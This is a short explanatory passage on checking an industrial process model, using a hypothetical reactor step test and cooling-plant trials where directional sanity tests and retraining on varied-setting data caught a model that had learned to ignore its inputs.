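In the small-step trial, operators would wait for hot feed and then cut the flow from 60 to 55 m³/h. The model predicts that this would cool the reactor from 92 to 91 °C, but the reactor would warm to 93.5 °C. It would still be below the 95 °C limit, and the engineers could see that the model had the direction of the temperature change wrong.

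They could also have found this before touching the valve. The researchers in the cooling trials had a similar problem, because the old controller had rarely varied its settings and the model learned to ignore them. Its predictions still looked accurate on past data. The team wrote a few dozen tests of how the predictions should change when one setting changes. For example, running too many chillers at low demand should use more energy. The team relied mainly on these tests to decide whether to install a new model. They also retrained the model only on data from periods when the AI had varied the settings, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

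In one such test at the invented plant, an engineer would ask the model what happens to the reactor when the water flow falls. The engineer could run the test in minutes and would know at once that "it gets cooler" is wrong. The plant would still need the small-step trial for a setting whose effect nobody knows in advance.
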